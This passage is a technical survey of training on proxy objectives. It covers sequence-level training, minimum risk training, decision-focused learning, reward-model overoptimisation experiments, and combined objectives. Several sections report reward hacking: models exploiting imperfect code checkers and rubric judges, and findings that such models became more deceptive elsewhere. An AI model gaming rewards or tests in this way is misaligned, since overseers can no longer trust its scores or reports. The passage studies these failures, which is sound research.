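Text generators usually learn by *teacher forcing*. At each step of a training sentence, the network receives the correct words so far and is trained to give the next correct word a high probability. In use, it receives the words it has already generated. If it makes a mistake in 2% of steps, about a third of its 20-word sentences contain at least one, and after the first mistake it is continuing a kind of sentence it was never trained on. Researchers call this *exposure bias*. This problem is separate from the mismatch between a loss on single words and a score for the whole output, such as BLEU.

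*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato et al., 2015) addressed both problems with one method, MIXER. The network generates its own sentence during training, and the sentence's BLEU or ROUGE-2 score is used as the reward. (ROUGE scores count the words or runs of words that a summary shares with a reference.) Training makes sentences with a high reward more probable. It also keeps some of the ordinary log loss, because a network that starts by generating random words would almost never receive a reward to learn from.

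*Minimum risk training* pursues the same aim by minimising the expected task loss,

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\sum_{(x,y)}\;\sum_{\hat y}P_\theta(\hat y\mid x)\,\Delta(\hat y,y),$$

where $\Delta(\hat y, y)$ is the loss for translating $x$ as $\hat y$ when the reference is $y$. Nobody can sum over all possible translations, so the algorithm draws a sample. A system described in *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) drew 20 per sentence and set the loss to 1 minus a smoothed BLEU score. The probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters even though BLEU does not, so the expected loss has a slope for the algorithm to follow.

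*Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) reported significant improvements over likelihood training for several language pairs. As with MIXER, such gains may come partly from training the network on its own sentences. In *Alleviate Exposure Bias in Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2021) changed the network's input instead of using the metric as a reward. They fed it a blend of similar words that it had predicted at the previous step, instead of the single correct word. BLEU and ROUGE-2 also improved, so a better score after sequence-level training doesn't prove that the metric had to be in the loss.

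The method also depends on a good choice of $\Delta$. Suppose a model translates the hospital's warning as "aspirin is forbidden for this patient" 80% of the time and as "the patient must take aspirin" 20% of the time. If $\Delta$ is based on simple word overlap, the correct paraphrase has a loss of 0.67 and the dangerous sentence has a loss of 0, so the expected loss is 0.53. Training can reduce it to 0 by making the model always produce the dangerous sentence.

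### Teaching a network to estimate the task loss

Bahdanau, Serdyuk and colleagues (2015), in *Task Loss Estimation for Sequence Prediction*, trained a speech recogniser to give each possible transcript a score that matches its task loss. The task loss here is the *edit distance*, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to correct the transcript. The recogniser then returns a transcript with a low score.

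If $F$ is the score, $y$ the correct transcript and $\hat y$ the one that the recogniser returns, then

$$L(\hat y)\;\le\;|F(y)|+|L(\hat y)-F(\hat y)|,$$

provided the search has found a transcript that scores no higher than the correct one. For example, let the correct transcript have a score of 0.1 instead of the ideal 0, and let the score of the returned transcript be wrong by 0.3. The returned transcript then has a score of at most 0.1, so its true loss is at most 0.4. Good estimates for these two transcripts are enough to guarantee a low task loss.

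The network estimates how much each possible next character would raise the lowest loss still achievable. If the correct word is "cat" and the network has produced "ca", adding "t" leaves that minimum unchanged, while adding "r" or stopping raises it by 1. These increases serve as training targets even when the output so far is wrong, so the network can learn from its own mistakes.

The baseline had the same architecture but used the log loss. Both recognisers trained on 81 hours of people reading aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*. The table shows the share of wrong characters on the test set.

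| External language model | Log loss | Task loss estimation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Standard | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| Extended | 3.9% | 4.1% |

The new loss reduced errors by 13% when the speech recogniser had no external language model, which is a separate program that estimates which word sequences are likely. Speech recognisers of the time normally used one. With the stronger of the two external language models, the new loss had no advantage, possibly because the language model corrected many of the same errors.

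Bahdanau and colleagues say the share of sentences with any error was consistently lower under the new loss, and conclude that the log loss may be a poor surrogate when there are very many classes. But in their table, the new loss gave a slightly higher share on the test set with either language model, for instance 64.6% against 63.4% with the standard language model.

Later speech systems more often minimised the expected number of wrong words over a list of candidate transcripts, which is a form of minimum risk training. Other researchers have trained a separate network to approximate a metric and used the network as a smooth surrogate. Like a reward model, the network can fail on unfamiliar outputs.

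### When the score rises and readers disagree

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) tested sequence-level training on a large scale in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*. They refined an English-to-French system with a reward closely related to BLEU. Its BLEU score rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44 on a scale from 0 to 6. The ratings show no improvement, though they can't rule out a small one. Wu and colleagues suggest that the small number of rated sentences, the modest gain in BLEU, and a mismatch between BLEU and real quality may explain this result.

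The disagreement was much larger in summarisation. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) trained one architecture on news articles with three losses, and people rated the summaries from 1 to 10.

| Training loss | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both, as a weighted sum | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

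Of the three models, the one trained on the reward alone had the best ROUGE score and by far the least readable summaries, so choosing by ROUGE alone would have selected the worst model. ROUGE rewards the right words but hardly measures whether they form good sentences. Likelihood penalises broken grammar but is a poor guide to which facts belong in a summary, so the two losses partly made up for each other's weaknesses.

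Learned metrics such as BLEURT were a natural next step. BLEURT is a neural network trained to predict human ratings of a translation from its similarity to a reference, so it can give credit for a paraphrase. But minimum risk training is also a thorough search for a metric's mistakes. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) applied it to several metrics and found sentences that BLEURT scores highly almost regardless of the reference, so a system can score well by outputting one of them instead of translating.

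Most developers use learned metrics less aggressively, to filter training data or to choose among several candidate translations. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) found that even this distorts the scores of individual translations. Evaluating with a different metric did not reliably fix this, because related metrics share errors. That year, the organisers of the WMT translation contest warned that their preliminary automatic ranking might favour systems that choose their outputs with such metrics, and said that human evaluation would decide the official ranking.

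The methods stayed in use longer than BLEU did as a reward. Using a reward model to train a chat model follows the same scheme as MIXER, with the reward model's score in place of BLEU.

### Forecasts that serve a decision

Some forecasts matter only because someone acts on them. Suppose two roads lead to the hospital, and today one takes 30 minutes and the other 31. A navigation system forecasts both times and sends the ambulance down the one with the shorter forecast time.

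| Forecast for the two roads | Mean squared error | Road chosen | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.9 and 30.8 minutes | 0.4 | The 31-minute road | 1 minute |
| 40 and 45 minutes | 148 | The 30-minute road | None |

By squared error, the forecast that picks the wrong road is hundreds of times better. *Decision-focused learning* trains the forecaster on the cost of the resulting decision instead. The time lost, which researchers call *regret*, has the same defect as the error rate, because it stays constant until the forecasts cross and then jumps. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore proposed a convex surrogate in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*. For two roads it reduces to

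$$\max(0,\;g-2d),$$

where $g$ is how much faster the better road really is and $d$ is how much faster the forecast makes it. The forecast of 30.9 and 30.8 has $g=1$ and $d=-0.1$, so its loss is 1.2. The forecast of 40 and 45 has $d=5$ and a loss of 0. This is a hinge loss again, with a margin that depends on how much the choice matters.

In *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017) used real data to train a network to forecast electricity demand for the next 24 hours. A scheduling program used the forecast to decide how much power to generate, and a shortage cost 100 times as much per unit as a surplus. Training the network on the cost of the schedule did 38.6% better than training it on squared error, although its forecasts had a higher squared error. But it did only 8.6% better than training on a squared error that gave more weight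 to the costly cases. If these figures are reductions in cost, reweighting the squared error was enough to achieve about 85% of the saving.

A forecaster trained this way may be useless for anything else. If a trip takes 30 minutes, a driver deciding when to leave home needs to know that, and a forecast of 40 will make them leave too early. The network also needs retraining if the scheduling costs change, while an accurate forecast would still be usable.

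### When a loss closer to the metric helps

The loss matters most when the model can't fit the data exactly, because it then determines which errors the model makes. This was the case with the single Gaussian that Theis and colleagues trained. It was also the case with the VAE, which produced blurry images because sixteen numbers can't describe every stroke of an eight. A gain from a new loss can therefore disappear when another part of the system improves, so developers should test the loss in the complete system.

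A proxy that is wrong about the best solution can still speed up training, if the algorithm corrects it with the real objective. Woodworth, Mishchenko and Bach (2023), in *Two Losses Are Better Than One*, do this for cases where the real objective $L$ is expensive to consult, for instance because a robot has to move. Each step minimises

$$\hat L(w)+\big\langle g_k-\nabla\hat L(w_k),\;w-w_k\big\rangle+\frac{1}{2\eta}\|w-w_k\|^2,$$

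where $\hat L$ is the cheap proxy, $g_k$ is one estimate of the real slope at the current parameters $w_k$, and the last term limits the size of the step. Let the real objective be $(w-3)^2$ and the proxy $(w-1)^2$. At $w=0$ their slopes are −6 and −2, so the correction is $-4w$. Without the limit on the step, the minimum of $(w-1)^2-4w$ is at exactly 3, although the proxy's own minimum is at 1. The method needs the proxy to have the right curvature, which for least squares one can obtain from the inputs without any labels. Its guarantees are for convex objectives, and it still requires some access to the real one, which a translation company can buy from readers only in small amounts.

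Without such access, it matters a lot whether the new loss changes the ideal solution. Equal weights in a diffusion model leave it unchanged, because a network that predicts the noise as well as possible at every noise level minimises the loss under any positive weights. Replacing likelihood with BLEU or ROUGE changes it, because a sentence can then get the top score without being a good translation or summary. A new weighting is therefore the safer change to try first, and it brought most of the benefit in the electricity experiment. Using a metric as a reward requires more care, such as keeping some likelihood in the loss and having people read the outputs while the score is still rising.

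## Experiments in which the true objective is known

A developer can have people judge outputs as the proxy score rises, plot their judgements alongside the score, and see where the two curves separate. Because human readers are expensive, most experiments on overoptimisation instead treat a cheaper standard as the truth, such as a second reward model, an exact formula or a set of hidden tests.

### Summaries judged by people

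In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) paid human raters to choose between summaries of Reddit posts. They fitted a reward model to these choices, then trained language models on its scores with the usual KL penalty. In 61% of comparisons, raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those the posters had written. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries.

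Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise against the reward model by training a series of models on an earlier version of it, with penalties of different strengths. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As the penalty weakened further, people's preference for the summaries fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's choices. When the researchers instead used ROUGE to pick the best of many summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model.

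The reward models were biased towards longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

Curves like these take a lot of labour to produce. Even the researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons, so each point needs many ratings.

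### A reward model in place of the raters

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost with a design that many later experiments copy:

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, fitted earlier to real human choices, serves as the *gold* reward. Its scores count as the truth by definition.
2. The gold model labels 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scores higher as the better one.
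3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn from 90,000 of these labels. They are the proxies.
4. The experimenters optimise a language model, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against one of the proxies.
5. They score its answers with both the proxy and the gold model at many stages.

The experimenters optimised the proxy score in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, the language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and they keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm changes the model's parameters so that answers with high proxy scores become more likely.

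The distance from the starting model is $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. The square root makes sense because shifting a normal distribution by $\delta$ standard deviations costs $\delta^2/2$ nats, so it is $d$ that grows in proportion to the shift. For best-of-n, the divergence follows from $n$ alone:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gold score:

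$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the initial gain, $\beta$ describes how quickly it wears off, and each method has its own values. The slope of the best-of-n curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For example, with the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$:

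| Answers per prompt | KL (nats) | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Choosing from 43 answers gives the best result here, and choosing from 60,000 loses most of the gain. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. This curve can't be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there would be infinite.

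Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it successfully predicted the results when they later extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$.

The fall in the gold score also rules out the simplest explanation, that the proxy differs from the gold score only by independent normal noise, because the gold score would then keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the $\beta$ term to extremal failure, such as a proxy that keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

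Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, so a KL budget that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores rather than divergence, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though they warn that this could depend on the training settings.

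### Larger proxies and more data

Larger proxy reward models reached higher peak scores on the true objective. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, and in reinforcement learning only $\beta$ had to change. A developer could therefore estimate the peak for a large reward model from experiments on smaller ones.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, but training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

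Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that the average gain over the starting model is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

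Here $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the prompt. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. The best of $m$ normal draws is, on average, at most $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the mean.

If $2pM$ is 10,000, the limit is about 4.3 standard deviations, and a KL budget above 9.2 nats can't raise it. A hundred times as much data raises the limit to only 5.3. Doubling the data increases the largest useful KL budget by just 0.7 nats.

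To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-reward design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. But the theory assumes that comparisons provide no information about answers outside the dataset, while a reward model is meant to score new answers. The theory also describes the best achievable result, which levels off, whereas Gao and colleagues' curves fall. The good fit is therefore better evidence that returns to data diminish quickly than that the theory's mechanism is correct.

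Collecting fresh labels during training may be a better use of the same money. If a developer splits a distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and retrains the proxy before each, Gao and colleagues' formula gives an extra gold score of $\beta d\log k$. They derived this by assuming that the coefficients stay the same at every stage, and did not test it.

### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses the same formula as Kwa and colleagues' result on KL penalties, which links the reward to the best model's probabilities. One can work backwards from a language model to the reward that it implicitly maximises, and fit the language model to human comparisons directly. The loss is

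$$g\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is now the strength of the KL penalty. DPO uses the logistic loss for $g$. A variant called SLiC uses the hinge loss, and another called IPO uses a squared error.

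Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested all three methods on the Reddit summaries, using models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven penalty strengths. As a proxy for true quality, they used how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the human one. With all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the divergence grew. With weak penalties, most models performed best after training on only a quarter of the data.

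Removing the reward model therefore doesn't remove overoptimisation. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the loss leaving too much undetermined, since it depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers in each comparison. Suppose each answer starts with a probability of 0.10. If training lowers the preferred answer to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.001, the loss falls, but about 0.15 of probability has moved to answers that nobody compared.

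The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but the best-of-n formula, a simple quadratic in $d$, fitted about equally well, so the data hardly distinguish them. The implicit reward's accuracy in picking the preferred answer was also only weakly related to the quality of the summaries, so a developer can't rely on it to decide when to stop.

With DPO, the smallest model overoptimised almost immediately and the largest overoptimised least. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that the true reward peaked at nearly the same divergence for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. The results may be compatible, because in DPO a larger language model is also a larger implicit reward model.

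### Rewards that are wrong by design

If the experimenters write both the proxy and the true reward as formulas, they don't need a gold model. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, did this with nine proxies in four simulated settings. They trained networks on each proxy, varying the number of parameters by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand. Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward as the networks grew, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. These are some of the nine:

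| Setting | True objective | Proxy | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic | Short commutes, smooth driving | Average speed in place of commute time | Fell suddenly |
| Epidemic restrictions | Balance of health, economic and political costs | Political cost left out | Fell suddenly |
| Insulin doses | Low expected cost to the patient | Low health risk | Fell without a sudden change |
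| Aeroplane game | High score | Surviving while shooting little | Did not fall |

In the traffic setting, small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, which can raise the average speed. If 20 cars all drive at 25 metres per second after the merge, the average is 25. If one car waits for ever and the other 19 drive at 30, the average is 28.5, but the waiting car never reaches its destination.

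Most of the proxies were positively correlated with the true reward, including several that led to harm. This agrees with El-Mhamdi and Hoang's warning about relying on such correlations.

Of the nine proxies, four gave the right quantities the wrong weights, and one of these was harmful. Another four replaced or omitted a quantity, and three of these were harmful. The ninth, which measured traffic speed on only part of the road, was also harmful. These results fit the earlier advice to try reweighting a loss before replacing it, but nine cases are very few, and longer training made one of the harmless proxies with the wrong weights harmful.

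The insulin result also depends on which objective the experimenters declare to be the true one. The larger networks lowered the patient's risk. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure only because they took the view of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, and a doctor might well disagree.

The sudden drops are a problem for extrapolation. Gao and colleagues found smooth curves, but they mainly varied the proxy and tried only two sizes of language model. They warn that their trends may not hold for a model that can deliberately manipulate the reward model. Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful behaviour by comparing each network with a smaller one that people had checked. Every detector they tested did about as well as guessing, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

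### Tests and checkers

Since 2025, much of the work on overoptimisation has moved to *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, where a program checks a final answer or runs tests on code. Experimenters can train on an imperfect checker and treat a stricter one as the true objective.

Suppose a checker passes a share $t$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong answers. A model that is right with probability $p$ then earns an average reward of $f + (t-f)p$, which rises with $p$ when $t > f$. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that the checker's errors mostly slow learning when $t-f$ is positive, and that more training stagnates or does harm when it is zero or negative. Letting wrong answers pass is often worse than failing right ones, for the same value of $t-f$.

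This analysis treats the two rates as fixed, but they can change. Say a checker passes every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, so the difference is 0.99. If all the wrong answers that pass share a feature the model can learn to produce, $f$ can rise to 100% for the wrong answers the model gives, and the difference falls to zero.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied systematic errors of this kind by tracking an imperfect checker against a true one. The outcome depended on how easily the model could learn the feature and on whether producing it conflicted with solving the task. When the two conflicted, performance could collapse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of such work, likewise concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. It cites a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Testing a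 checker on a fixed set of answers may therefore badly underestimate its errors during training, though the synthesis notes that nobody has measured this directly.

Most of these errors were artificial, but *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied natural gaps in a public set of programming tests. Before training, it predicted where wrong programs would pass for each task, then compared the predictions with what happened when models from three families were trained on those tests.

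Hidden tests are a good measure of whether code works but a poor measure of whether a model cheated. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that a program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may contain an honest mistake. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that hidden tests added very little to the detection of reward hacking in programming tasks, while a language model that read the code was highly effective in clear cases. Hidden tests can therefore show that a proxy score has stopped tracking success, but finding out why requires reading the programs.

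### Rubrics and a panel of judges

For medical advice and other open-ended questions, developers increasingly use *rubrics*. Each rubric lists weighted criteria for a good answer to one prompt. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. Their gold standard was a panel of three frontier models from different companies, which applied the same rubrics. At regular intervals, they counted the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted but all three panel members rejected.

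| Training judge | Wrongly accepted, medicine | Wrongly accepted, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% at first, 65% later | 63% at first, 75% later |
| Strong | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

Before training, the weak judge wrongly accepted only about 10% of all medical criteria. The much higher rates in the table cover only the new acceptances that training added. The weak judge typically erred by accepting an answer that met half of a two-part criterion or was merely on the right topic. The strong judge made about one seventh as many errors, of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions.

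The difference also appeared on an outside medical benchmark. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in wrong acceptances under the weak judge, so the pattern did not depend on size, at least in this range.

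Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without using the panel. They had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end.

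A better judge could not make up for what the rubrics left out. Even with the strong judge, the panel using the rubrics preferred the trained model, while strong judges without rubrics preferred the original model. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The gold standard here reliably measured only whether an answer met the rubric.

### When the gold standard shares the proxy's errors

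Mahmoud and colleagues say that their panel is not the ground truth, although it agreed with human graders about as well as people agree with each other. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also uses a stronger judge as its gold standard, gives a reason to worry less about this: a judge with a fixed bias shifts its whole curve up or down, but can't make the proxy curve rise while the gold curve falls.

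The judge biases that matter in training usually vary with the answer rather than adding the same amount to every score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias part. Suppose the training judge adds two points for every extra 100 words and the gold judge adds one. If answers grow by 100 words without getting any better, the proxy score rises by two and the gold score by one, so half of the proxy gain looks real. If the gold judge instead deducts points for length, the gold score falls while the proxy score rises, even though quality hasn't changed.

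Gao and colleagues' experiment has the same weakness, because the gold model and the proxies share an architecture. They acknowledge that reward models are substantially correlated, and that their set-up leaves out any difference between what labellers chose and what people wanted. This makes the results from Stiennon and colleagues' raters and the outside medical benchmark valuable, since they show the same rise and fall when the true objective is measured differently.

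### Effects beyond the rewarded task

A gold score for the training task also doesn't measure changes in how a model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which learned to exploit their rewards in training also became more likely to behave badly in other situations. Wang and colleagues describe evidence of similar changes, including deception, and say that some of this behaviour survived later safety training.

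Their hypothesis is that a model which practises shortcuts learns a general strategy of satisfying the evaluator instead of doing the task. Findings of this kind show that the behaviour can spread to other tasks, but not how often it does so in ordinary training. Even so, a model could have an excellent gold score on its programming tasks and still have become less trustworthy in conversation. To rule this out, experimenters would have to test it on tasks for which it never received a reward.

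## Experiments on combined objectives

When training on one proxy produces outputs that people dislike, a natural response is to add a criterion that penalises the fault. The new objective needs a rule for trading the criteria against each other. Researchers have compared many of these rules on real models, and simple ones have often done surprisingly well.

### Letting the final metric choose the weights

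In the early 2000s, statistical translation systems ranked candidate translations by a weighted sum of scores for qualities such as fluency, length and how well the phrases matched the source. Developers usually chose the weights that made good translations most probable. In *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (2003), Franz Och instead chose the weights that gave the best result on the evaluation metric, such as BLEU.

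The metric is constant except where the top candidate changes, so it has no useful gradient. Och's method varies one weight at a time. Suppose "aspirin is forbidden for this patient" scores 2 for matching the source and 1 for fluency, while "the patient must take aspirin" scores 1 and 3. If matching has weight 1 and fluency has weight $w$, the totals are $2+w$ and $1+3w$. These lines cross at $w=0.5$, so the system outputs the correct sentence for every weight below 0.5 and the dangerous one for every weight above it. The algorithm finds all such crossings for a set of sentences, which divide the weight's range into intervals where the metric is constant. It picks the interval with the best metric value and moves on to the next weight.

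Och found that training on a metric often gave significantly better results on that metric. This doesn't show that readers preferred the translations. With simple word overlap as the metric, the method would choose a weight above 0.5 here. But tuning a handful of weights leaves much less room to exploit a metric than training the millions of parameters in a neural network, because the system can only output candidates that some mix of the original scores ranks first.

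### Metrics with no known formula

Jiang, Adigun and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Black-box Metrics with Adaptive Surrogates*, extended the idea to metrics that a developer can measure but not write down. They assume that the metric $M$ is roughly an increasing function $\psi$ of a few surrogate losses:

$$M(\theta)=\psi\big(\ell_1(\theta),\dots,\ell_K(\theta)\big)+\epsilon(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\epsilon$ is whatever the surrogates can't explain. In a test for a disease, $\ell_1$ might be the average hinge loss on patients who have it and $\ell_2$ the average on those who don't. The function $\psi$ is unknown, so the algorithm estimates its slope at the current model:

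1. Make many small random changes to the parameters, and record how the surrogates and the metric change.
2. Fit a linear function that predicts the change in the metric from the changes in the surrogates. Its coefficients are the current exchange rates between the surrogates.
3. Set a lower target for each surrogate, in proportion to its coefficient.
4. Search for parameters that bring every surrogate down to its target or below.
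5. Repeat from the new model.

Suppose one change lowers $\ell_1$ by 0.10, raises $\ell_2$ by 0.02 and lowers the metric by 0.018. Another raises $\ell_1$ by 0.05, lowers $\ell_2$ by 0.10 and leaves the metric the same. The coefficients are then 0.2 and 0.1, so at the current model, reducing $\ell_1$ lowers the metric twice as much as reducing $\ell_2$ by the same amount. The coefficients can differ at the next model. The algorithm converges to a point where the estimated metric has almost no slope, but how good that point is depends on how well the surrogates explain the metric.

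Jiang and colleagues tested the method on linear models. In one experiment the training labels were themselves proxies. For example, the model learned to predict whether two listings described the same business from labels that recorded whether they had the same phone number. Only a smaller validation set had the true labels. The table shows the share of wrong answers on test data.

| Task | Logistic regression | Same, with adjusted threshold | Adaptive, hinge losses | Adaptive, sigmoid losses |
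|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person a woman? (proxy: listed as a wife) | 0.333 | 0.322 | 0.314 | 0.314 |
| Same business? (proxy: same phone number) | 0.340 | 0.251 | 0.256 | 0.236 |

Moving the threshold of an ordinary classifier achieved 86% of the best improvement on the business data. Jiang and colleagues call these results mixed and argue that everyone who proposes a method for custom metrics should compare it with this simple adjustment. Their own method gave the best results at most noise levels when the training data had noisy features for one group of people and the validation data were clean.

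### Pixels and a discriminator

Image translation is a clear example of two losses making up for each other's faults. In *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (2017), Isola, Zhu and colleagues trained a network to turn a map of labels, such as road, car and building, into a street photograph. Its training loss was a discriminator's loss plus 100 times the average difference in pixel values. To score the results, they had another network label the generated photographs and compared its labels with the original map.

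| Training loss | Share of pixels labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Pixel difference | 0.42 |
| Discriminator | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.66 |
| (Real photographs) | 0.80 |

The pixel loss alone gave blurry pictures, for the same reason that the VAE drew grey eights, while the discriminator alone gave sharp pictures with visual artefacts. For the reverse task of turning photographs into label maps, the pixel loss alone did better than the combination. A photograph has more or less one correct label map, so there was no blur for a discriminator to correct.

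### Many tasks in one network

A network for a self-driving car may have to detect objects, estimate distances and mark lanes, each with its own loss. If developers simply add the losses, the task with the largest gradients can dominate. *Improved optimization strategies for deep Multi-Task Networks* (2021) describes two common remedies: adapting the task weights during training, or altering the gradients when tasks conflict.

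A well-known example of the latter, often called gradient surgery, removes from each task's step the part that would harm the other task. Suppose task 1 improves fastest in the direction $(2,0)$ and task 2 in the direction $(-1,1)$. Their sum is $(1,1)$, which is at right angles to $(-1,1)$, so a small step that way doesn't help task 2. After surgery the two steps become $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$, and their sum, $(1,2)$, helps both tasks. But the ordinary sum points in the same direction if task 2 is given a weight of 4/3, since it is then $(2/3,\,4/3)$.

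The right weight may change during training, so this example doesn't prove that fixed weights are enough, but in experiments they usually were. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that a plain sum of the losses matched or beat specialised methods in popular supervised and reinforcement learning settings when used with the usual regularisation and stabilisation techniques from single-task training. They suggest that many of these methods work partly as regularisers. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, ran large experiments on language and vision tasks and also found that specialised methods gave no gain over ordinary training on a weighted average. They point to common training pitfalls that can cause suboptimal results, so a developer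 should tune the simple baseline carefully before trying a more complex method.

Later work has focused on how to choose the weights and on the limits of fixed ones. Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi, in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023), proposed an efficient search for good weights when there are many tasks. Hu, Xian and colleagues, in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023), proved that when tasks share a linear network too small for all of them, weighted sums can miss some balanced solutions altogether. The experiments of 2022 suggest that such solutions rarely mattered on the benchmarks of the time, though they might matter more in a network with less spare capacity.

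### Reward ensembles and the KL penalty

Training a language model on a reward model nearly always includes a second criterion, a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, so it restrains both. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using Gao and colleagues' gold-reward design with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement between raters. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which significantly lowered the final gold score.

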